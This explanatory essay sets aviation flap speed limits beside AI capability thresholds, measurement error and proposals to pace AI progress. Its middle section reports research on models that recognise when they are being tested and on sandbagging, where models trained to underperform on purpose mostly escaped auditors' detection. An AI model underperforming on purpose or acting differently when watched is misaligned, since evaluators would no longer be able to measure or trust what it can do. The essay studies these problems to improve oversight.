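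Aviation uses numerical probabilities, as in the rule on automatic devices, but engineers can base them on the failure rates of parts that have flown for millions of hours. AI has a much shorter record, and attackers change their methods in response to safeguards, a problem engineers don't face when designing flaps to withstand gusts.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, and a numerical limit would need both. Google's biological and cyber thresholds refer to "expected harm", a term from probability, without stating an amount.

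Companies also judge risk partly by comparison with their competitors. Google may count a deployment as adding little risk if another public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, show that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor. This reasoning has merit because withholding a model does little good if attackers can use another one. But an aircraft manufacturer cannot raise its VFE because pilots of a competitor's aircraft fly too fast, and if every AI developer reasoned this way, the acceptable level of risk could rise without anyone choosing it.

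### Safety margins

AI frameworks have some counterparts to the margins in flap limits, and most of them concern time or uncertainty.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to detect when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The size of this "safety buffer" therefore depends on how quickly models are improving. When a model triggers an alert, Google investigates and prepares a response. If it decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense if the threshold was too sensitive, but Google can also use up the buffer through repeated changes.

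OpenAI treats the result of any single evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to elicit its abilities. It also starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Because of this caution, OpenAI had 25 days between the first warning about Astra and the formal decision.

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, called for evaluations to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A replacement version of the policy, also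 now out of date, allowed deployment if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

Six sounds much more generous than aviation's factor of 1.5, but the two numbers are not comparable. Engineers know what a margin in load is worth in speed, whereas nobody knows what a sixfold increase in effective computing power is worth in harm. It is easier to say how long the buffer would last. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective computing power grows ninefold. At that rate a model would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months:

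log 6 / log 9 ≈ 0.82 years

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached, and explain how they will decide whether the risk is acceptable. When deciding whether to deploy the model, they must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model, and safeguards that people get around. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but does not specify its size, so two signatories could comply with very different margins.

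### How the frameworks score

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI published an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

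A combination of the companies' best practices would have scored only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation, the group of criteria that includes setting thresholds. This was the lowest of the four groups; the figure for governance was 75 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, while methods of analysing AI risk may still be under development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

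These scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and they involve subjective judgement. They also predate the 2026 versions of the Google and Anthropic policies. A low score suggests that an outsider reading the framework would struggle to predict what the company will do, and a placard is mainly meant to make such predictions possible. The score does not show that the company's models are dangerous.

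### A limit without an equation

An equation links airspeed to the load on a flap, but none links a capability level to an amount of harm, so critics could reasonably conclude that any capability threshold is arbitrary. The harm from a given capability can also change over time. Google argues that automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model with strong hacking skills. If so, the same capability might do less harm in two years than it does today.

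Defenders of thresholds can reply that the Air Corps also relied on experience rather than theory when it adopted the factor of 1.5 in 1930, and that waiting for a complete theory would have left it with no limit.

A limit can be useful before anyone can derive it, but the engineers of 1930 had to guess only the size of the margin. They already knew how load depends on speed, and they could test their assumptions in flight, as Doolittle had done in 1924. AI developers have to guess the corresponding relationship as well as the margin. The engineers also learned from accidents, each of which destroyed one aeroplane. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to correct the limit afterwards.

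Experience can therefore replace an equation more fully for some dangers than for others. Cyberattacks are frequent and range from trivial to very serious, so developers and governments could compare what models can do with the losses that follow, and adjust the thresholds over time. Biological attacks that kill thousands are too rare for this. If the chance of one were 5 per cent a year, there would be a 60 per cent chance of a decade without any. If AI doubled the annual chance to 10 per cent, the chance of a decade without any would still be 35 per cent, so ten years without an attack would be weak evidence that the threshold was in the right place.

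## Can a model's capability be measured as reliably as airspeed?

No current test measures a dangerous capability as reliably as an airspeed indicator measures speed. Regulators cap the error of an airspeed system at a few per cent, but a capability evaluation can be wrong by an unknown amount, usually because the model could have done better than it did in the test.

### From air pressure to knots

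An airspeed indicator works by comparing two pressures, according to CFI Notebook's *Airspeed Indicator*. A forward-facing pitot tube catches the oncoming air, while separate vents sense the static pressure of the surrounding atmosphere. At the speeds at which crews use flaps, the difference is very nearly the dynamic pressure, q. The instrument converts this to a speed using the standard density of air at sea level (ρ₀):

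V = √(2q / ρ₀)

An airspeed indicator on any aeroplane shows 180 knots when the dynamic pressure is 5,250 newtons per square metre. It therefore measures almost exactly the pressure that loads the flap.

The airspeed reading is slightly wrong because the aeroplane disturbs the air around it. Section 25.1323 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires manufacturers to calibrate each airspeed system in flight. The installation error, excluding the indicator's own calibration error, may not exceed 3 per cent or five knots, whichever is greater. In the wording that the aviation website Pilotfriend reproduces, this limit applies up to VFE when the flaps are extended.

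A 3 per cent error at 180 knots is 5.4 knots, so a crew reading 180 could be flying at about 185, which adds about 6 per cent to the load on the flap. This rarely matters, because the imaginary airliner approaches at about 130 knots. Ice or insects can block a pitot tube and cause a much larger error, but the crew can compare the reading with a second instrument.

### How developers test a model

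*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, describes three methods. Comparison takes the fewest resources. If a new model consistently scores lower on biology questions than one already judged safe, the developer may infer that the new model is safe too. A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation covers a large part of an attack from start to finish. For example, novices might attempt harmless versions of the steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and some without, so that testers can compare their success rates.

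Someone then has to interpret the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk but still difficult, and developers have not settled how much evidence should be enough to conclude that a model has crossed one.

Testers also have little to calibrate capability tests against. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of designing them, and often have no stable ground truth for judging the results. An engineer can check an airspeed indicator against a known speed, but nobody has a set of models whose ability to help with a biological attack is already known.

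### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. They might ask the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting), or they might collect several answers from it and keep the best (best-of-N).

These simple techniques can change a result dramatically. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts, and the user can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

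1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

A tester who allows one attempt would record a weak model, while a patient attacker would have a fairly useful one.

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as these two. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. It also could not confirm the sixfold buffer in one field, and had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was the least serious of these lapses, since Anthropic had used the extra days to improve its elicitation.

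Anthropic responded by extending the interval between evaluations to six months, so that staff would not have to rush. This probably makes each evaluation better, but it allows more growth in effective computing power between evaluations. If that power grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 3 in six.

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone. This was a sensible precaution, but it also meant that Anthropic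 could no longer rely on the threshold to decide when to take extra care.

A model's score also depends on how much computing power testers allow it. A model may fail because it ran out of budget, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that low-budget tests may understate the capability of newer models more than that of older ones. But a model that runs out of budget wouldn't necessarily have succeeded with a larger one. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model reached its limit on about 81 per cent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking problems. Simulating much larger budgets barely improved its success rate, so it may have been using its budget unproductively. Testers need to try larger budgets to tell whether the limit caused a failure.

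Unlike an airspeed reading, which needs to be right only when the pilot looks at it, a capability reading has to stay right for as long as people use the model. Even a thorough test can become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later. Attackers might also combine two models that testers examined only separately, one good at ideas and the other at practical details.

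### Tests that are too easy or too familiar

A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a test called ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that a model has at least the ability the test requires, but a much stronger model would get the same score, just as an airspeed indicator that stopped at 180 knots would give the same reading at any higher speed.

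A test has leaked, or contaminated the training data, if the model was trained on the test's questions or answers. The model may then reproduce a memorized solution instead of working one out, which is why OpenAI gave Astra a second test.

Leaked test answers usually make a model look more capable than it is, which is the less dangerous mistake for a safety limit. The exception is when developers judge a new model by comparing it with an old one. If the old model had memorised some of the answers and the new one had not, the new model could score lower and appear safe despite being more capable.

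### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use, and asked each model up to five questions about where each record came from. They calculated the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen evaluation record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1.

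The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each company's family scored highest, so the problem is likely to grow. But the researchers measured whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would notice one unprompted and act on it. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would, but also cites a model that Hua and colleagues trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that a safety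 claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the benchmark measures. A high recognition score is therefore a reason to examine a result more closely, but not enough to discard it. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

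Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be a more direct threat to a capability limit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. The researchers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. One team prepared five models and trained two to do worse than they could on certain tests. The other three performed honestly but had distracting habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

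The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three of the others. Tossing a coin would get two or three right on average. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team got two right.

Restoring the hidden abilities was easier than detecting that a model was hiding them. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of a task restored their full performance every time. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming. This ambiguity matters less for enforcing a limit, because testers mainly need to know what a model can do, not why it did badly before. However, they need enough access to train the model, not just to ask it questions. The method may also work less well outside the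 experiment. The researchers built the underperformance into the models themselves, and underperformance that a model developed on its own might be harder to correct.

### What a failed test proves

Success on a capability test is much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a realistic network without help can break into that kind of network, but a model that fails may simply have been unlucky, poorly prompted or short of computing power.

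Part of the uncertainty is statistical. Suppose a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task. Its true success rate, p, might still be above zero. A common approach is to find the highest rate at which 20 straight failures would still happen one time in 20:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 14 per cent

An attacker with ten attempts and a 14 per cent chance on each would succeed at least once about 78 per cent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

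| Failed attempts in testing | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Given nine successes between them, two equally good models would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time.

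More attempts would fix this, and for cyberattacks they are fairly cheap. 300 attempts would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of a successful run by a recent OpenAI model on a much harder network. But repetition only reduces error due to chance. If the testers use poor prompts or leave out a tool that attackers have, all 300 attempts share the same flaw, and the 1 per cent in the table is wrong by an amount that no statistical formula can estimate.

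### From no successes to no failures

AISI's tests of three OpenAI models show how abruptly a capability reading can change. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

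AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, which belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, this one had no planted way in. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote of the network, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

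*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off their safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. The network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and one of Windows' security features was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

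AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The successes therefore show that the models could defeat a network that was easier than the one AISI meant to build. The error matters less for comparing the models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed.

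Other tests show a smaller jump. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, which sets challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on medium ones and from 17 to 39 on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the challenges are for models.

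The design of a test can exaggerate a jump. If an attack has 32 steps and a model must complete all of them, its chance of success is the chance of completing one step, r, multiplied by itself 32 times:

r = 90 per cent: 0.90³² ≈ 3 per cent

r = 99 per cent: 0.99³² ≈ 72 per cent

A model whose success rate on each step rises from 90 to 99 per cent goes from almost always failing the whole attack to usually completing it. Real attacks are less tidy, since models can retry a step or find another route, but this suggests how steady improvement could look like a sudden leap on Zero Energy. The leap would still matter, because a real attacker also has to complete the whole attack.

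Even with a perfect record, people could disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum quotes a Meta threshold that a model reaches if it can automatically take over a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". A critic could argue that Zero Energy was too small to qualify, or that a network with a faulty router did not follow best practice.

### How large a margin?

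A safety margin can compensate for an inaccurate instrument if its maximum error is known. A crew whose airspeed system may be wrong by up to 3 per cent can stay below 180 knots by keeping the reading below about 175. Capability tests have no known maximum error, so a developer cannot be sure that any margin below the threshold is large enough. On a test like Zero Energy, one model might score zero and the next 100 per cent.

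A partial solution is to measure how many steps of a task a model completes, since this number can rise before the model can finish the task. In AISI's simpler 32-step attack, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the end, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished, but it averaged 16. A rule that counted only finished attacks would have classed Opus 4.6 as incapable, while an alert set at half the steps would have flagged it. This method works best for dangers with steps that testers can count, such as many cyberattacks.

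Testers can also try to get more out of a model than attackers could. The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse requests, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. If these versions fail even with generous budgets and good tools, an ordinary attacker will probably fail too. Testers cannot use tools that do not exist yet, so the Forum suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time.

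Someone has to bear the consequences of the remaining uncertainty. In August, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical capability, without waiting for proof that the model had one. If every developer did this, some models would get strong safeguards they did not need, and this would happen more often as capabilities became harder to rule out. Pilots make a similar trade-off when they lose a reliable airspeed reading. They set a pitch and engine power that they know will keep the aeroplane within its limits, even if another setting would be more efficient. For an AI model, this would mean choosing safeguards strong enough for the highest capability that tests have not ruled out.

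## Could a limit be set on how fast AI capability grows?

Regulators could in principle limit how fast AI capability grows, but they would first need a unit for that growth. Some of the available units are hard to measure, and developers could easily meet limits based on the others without slowing the progress that matters. Still, a bill being developed in Congress would let the government require such limits, and Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small one.

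### Why growth matters

VFE caps an aeroplane's airspeed while its flaps are extended. The load on a flap depends on the current airspeed, not on how quickly the aeroplane reached it. If airspeed corresponds to a model's capability, then growth in capability corresponds to acceleration, which VFE does not limit.

Acceleration still matters to the crew, because flaps take time to retract. An aeroplane that is 20 knots below VFE and gaining 2 knots a second will reach the limit in ten seconds. Safeguards for AI also take time. If capability grows by g points a month on some scale, and new safeguards take t months to build and test, the developer needs a warning at least this far below the threshold:

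margin = g × t

Suppose capability rises by 1 point a month and safeguards take six months to build. An alert set 6 points below the threshold gives just enough notice. If capability grows twice as fast, the same alert gives only three months' notice, and the model reaches the threshold before its safeguards are ready. The developer can set the alert further below the threshold, build safeguards faster or slow the growth.

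In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed an open letter that summer asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

### Proposed speed limits

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them, such as computing power. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*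 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency powers, but not limits on capability growth.

A company could break a limit on capability growth by accident, because it learns what a model can do only after training it. A limit on computing power would be easier to obey, because the company can plan its use in advance.

Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. If this clause had the same delay, a developer improving its models at twice its earlier pace would make what used to be three years' progress before any limit applied.

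Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, an accelerating loop in which AI models build better AI models. The limit would be a waiting period between training a model and using it to improve later ones. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which cites Reuters, Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will start with an experimental 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

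A waiting period of W days limits how many times a year a new model can help build its successor:

maximum generations per year = 365 / W

That gives about 26 generations with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90. The 14-day wait would hardly slow the loop unless new generations arrived every few weeks. The formula also doesn't limit the size of each step, so a developer could comply by making fewer but larger improvements.

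In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate and thinks development should stop. He considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and six 90-day waits would total almost 18 months. The real delay would be shorter either way, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

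California legislators are considering a similar rule. Senate Bill 27, introduced on 8 December, would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the waiting period would start from the developer's last change to the model's parameters. Otherwise, a company could finish a rough version early, let the wait expire and then improve it. During the wait, the company could still test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

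### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a threshold for the pace of AI progress. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the overall rate. Crossing the threshold calls for more precautions, but Anthropic has not promised to stay below it.

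In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them on average about 12 times faster at their own work, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The models themselves, however, were improving about twice as fast as before. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and it may not produce anything useful.

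The estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. It did not try the unreleased models itself.

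METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
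|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analytical choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Readers cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and it creates a problem for a speed limit, because the data that would show whether a company is complying could also help its competitors accelerate.

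METR also examined Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 in the private version and judged it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It thought the public report had understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An airspeed indicator, with its permitted error of 3 per cent, could not reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

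METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. METR's May review of the previous risk report (2026) had also agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one.

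On 10 November, in an amended filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The policy allows for either observed or expected acceleration, and the company said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. Acting on a forecast is cautious and avoids disputes over small differences in measurement, but it makes the decision hard for outsiders to check because the forecasts METR saw are among the redacted evidence.

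Others thought the evidence was already sufficient. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

Part of the difficulty is that METR compared the present with 2024 and 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was already 1.3 times as fast in METR's baseline period as in the policy's, a further 1.9-fold speedup would bring the total to about 2.5. But if only the acceleration caused by AI counts, and AI caused 80 per cent of a doubling in the pace of progress, the relevant figure is 1.8. A company could therefore fall on either side of the threshold even if everyone agreed on the data.

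### What to count

The table compares four units that a regulator might use.

| Unit | Who could measure it | How a developer could meet the number but miss its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a capability index | The developer, or outsiders who can test unreleased models | Improve abilities that the index leaves out |
| Length of task completed | Independent evaluators, while they have hard enough tasks | Make models cheaper and more reliable at tasks of the same length |
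| Computing power for training | The developer, data-centre operators or inspectors with access to records | Get more capability from the same computing power |
| Computing power for research | The same people, if they can agree on what counts as research | Relabel the work, or expand the total so that a fixed share buys more |

A growth rate is harder to measure than a level because it combines two scores and two dates. Suppose one model scores 150 on an index and the next scores 160, and each score has a typical error of 3 points, or about 2 per cent. If the errors are independent, the error in the gain is:

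√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

That is more than 40 per cent of the 10-point gain. The choice of dates can also distort the measured rate. A gain of 10 points in four months is a rate of 30 points a year, but if the developer reveals the second model four months late, the rate appears to be 15. METR reduced this problem by using the date when most Anthropic employees got access to a model. Mowshowitz notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so a regulator who saw only public releases would have measured a slower pace.

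The choice of index matters too. Epoch AI, a research group, looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found strong evidence of it in three. A regulator who had picked the fourth might have concluded that capability growth had not sped up.

Task length has a more intuitive meaning. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human professional. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, this length was growing about tenfold a year by METR's 2026 update, compared with about threefold before 2024. One year of growth at the newer rate is therefore roughly equal to two years at the older rate, which would make a factor of nine. However, the newsletter Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of METR's hardest tasks, which left no good upper bound on its ability, so some of the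 acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a rule holding compute growth to its previous rate would not have prevented it.

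Research compute is closer to the cause of capability growth, because it includes experiments and the AI agents that help run them. Senate Bill 27 would cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes to frontier research. If a company that uses 60 per cent of its computing power for research tripled its total, it could comply with a 40 per cent cap and still double its research compute. Verifying the share could also be difficult. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion.

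A regulator could avoid some of these problems by setting a schedule instead of a rate. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Because a schedule uses a capability level and a date, it avoids the error from subtracting two scores. It would also let a company that was behind catch up, whereas a limit on each company's own growth would protect the leader.

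### What a slower pace would buy

A slower pace would give evaluators more time to test models and developers more time to fix the problems the tests revealed. How much time it would add depends largely on competitors the limit doesn't cover.

Suppose US developers are eight months ahead of China's and halve their pace while Chinese developers keep theirs. China catches up after 16 months. In that time, the US makes progress that would have taken eight months at its original pace, so the slowdown adds eight months. A milder or sharper slowdown would change when China caught up, but the added time would still be eight months, the same as the original lead.

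Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei also favours coordination with China, but rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Comparing the slowdown with the current US lead underestimates how long the US could slow down alone if Chinese developers depend on American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese developers do, because they can train their models on the outputs of US models and steal US algorithms. A domestic limit would then slow both countries, though probably not equally.

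Delay would also mean more deaths if AI speeds up medical progress. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still expects progress to seem fast under a limit. On METR's central estimate, halving Anthropic's current pace would return it to the pace of 2024 and 2025.

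## Who checks the limit before it takes effect?

The aviation regulator, or someone acting for it, checks the manufacturer's work on a flap speed limit before the aeroplane enters service. The developer of a frontier AI model mostly checks its own work. Outside evaluators see what the developer agrees to show them, and none in the United States can stop a release.

### How an aeroplane gets its certificate

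The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the sequence into seven phases. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design, and the FAA decides which rules the design must meet. If existing rules do not cover an unusual feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The manufacturer then drafts plans for proving compliance with each rule by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. For the flaps of an imaginary airliner, it might propose to calculate the loads at 180 knots, compare them with measurements in flight, and test a flap in a laboratory up to its ultimate load. Before anyone has the results, the FAA reviews the plans and decides what will count as a pass, so the manufacturer can't choose its tests according to which ones the flap passed.

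During testing, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the approved drawings, since testing an unusually strong flap would prove little about the flaps airlines will use. The FAA then authorises and oversees the official flight tests. Finally, the manufacturer completes the flight manual, which contains VFE and the other operating limits, and the FAA issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate certificate. Each aeroplane also needs its own, which the regulator can later revoke, according to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024).

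The applicant remains responsible for the design after the FAA approves it. A certification guide by the FAA and the aviation industry gives the applicant full legal responsibility for complying with the rules.

### Company employees who act for the regulator

As federal law allows, the FAA delegates some of the checking to qualified people and organisations, including units of employees inside the manufacturer. An engineer in one of these units, whose salary the manufacturer still pays, might review a colleague's calculation of flap loads and find, on the FAA's behalf, that it complies.

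The FAA delegates this work mainly because it has too few experts. The agency's *Airworthiness Certification*, last updated in April 2020, lists just over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals in its certification service, who oversee nearly all US civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Delegation gives them more expertise to draw on, and it has been part of the US aviation safety system since the 1920s. Another reason is that the people who know a new design best tend to work for the company that created it.

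The FAA says it remains directly involved in testing new features and has "never allowed companies to police themselves". That claim is hardest to defend in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. The aircraft was an update of an existing 737, so the FAA amended the old type certificate instead of issuing a new one. The update included MCAS, software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS operated only with the flaps retracted.

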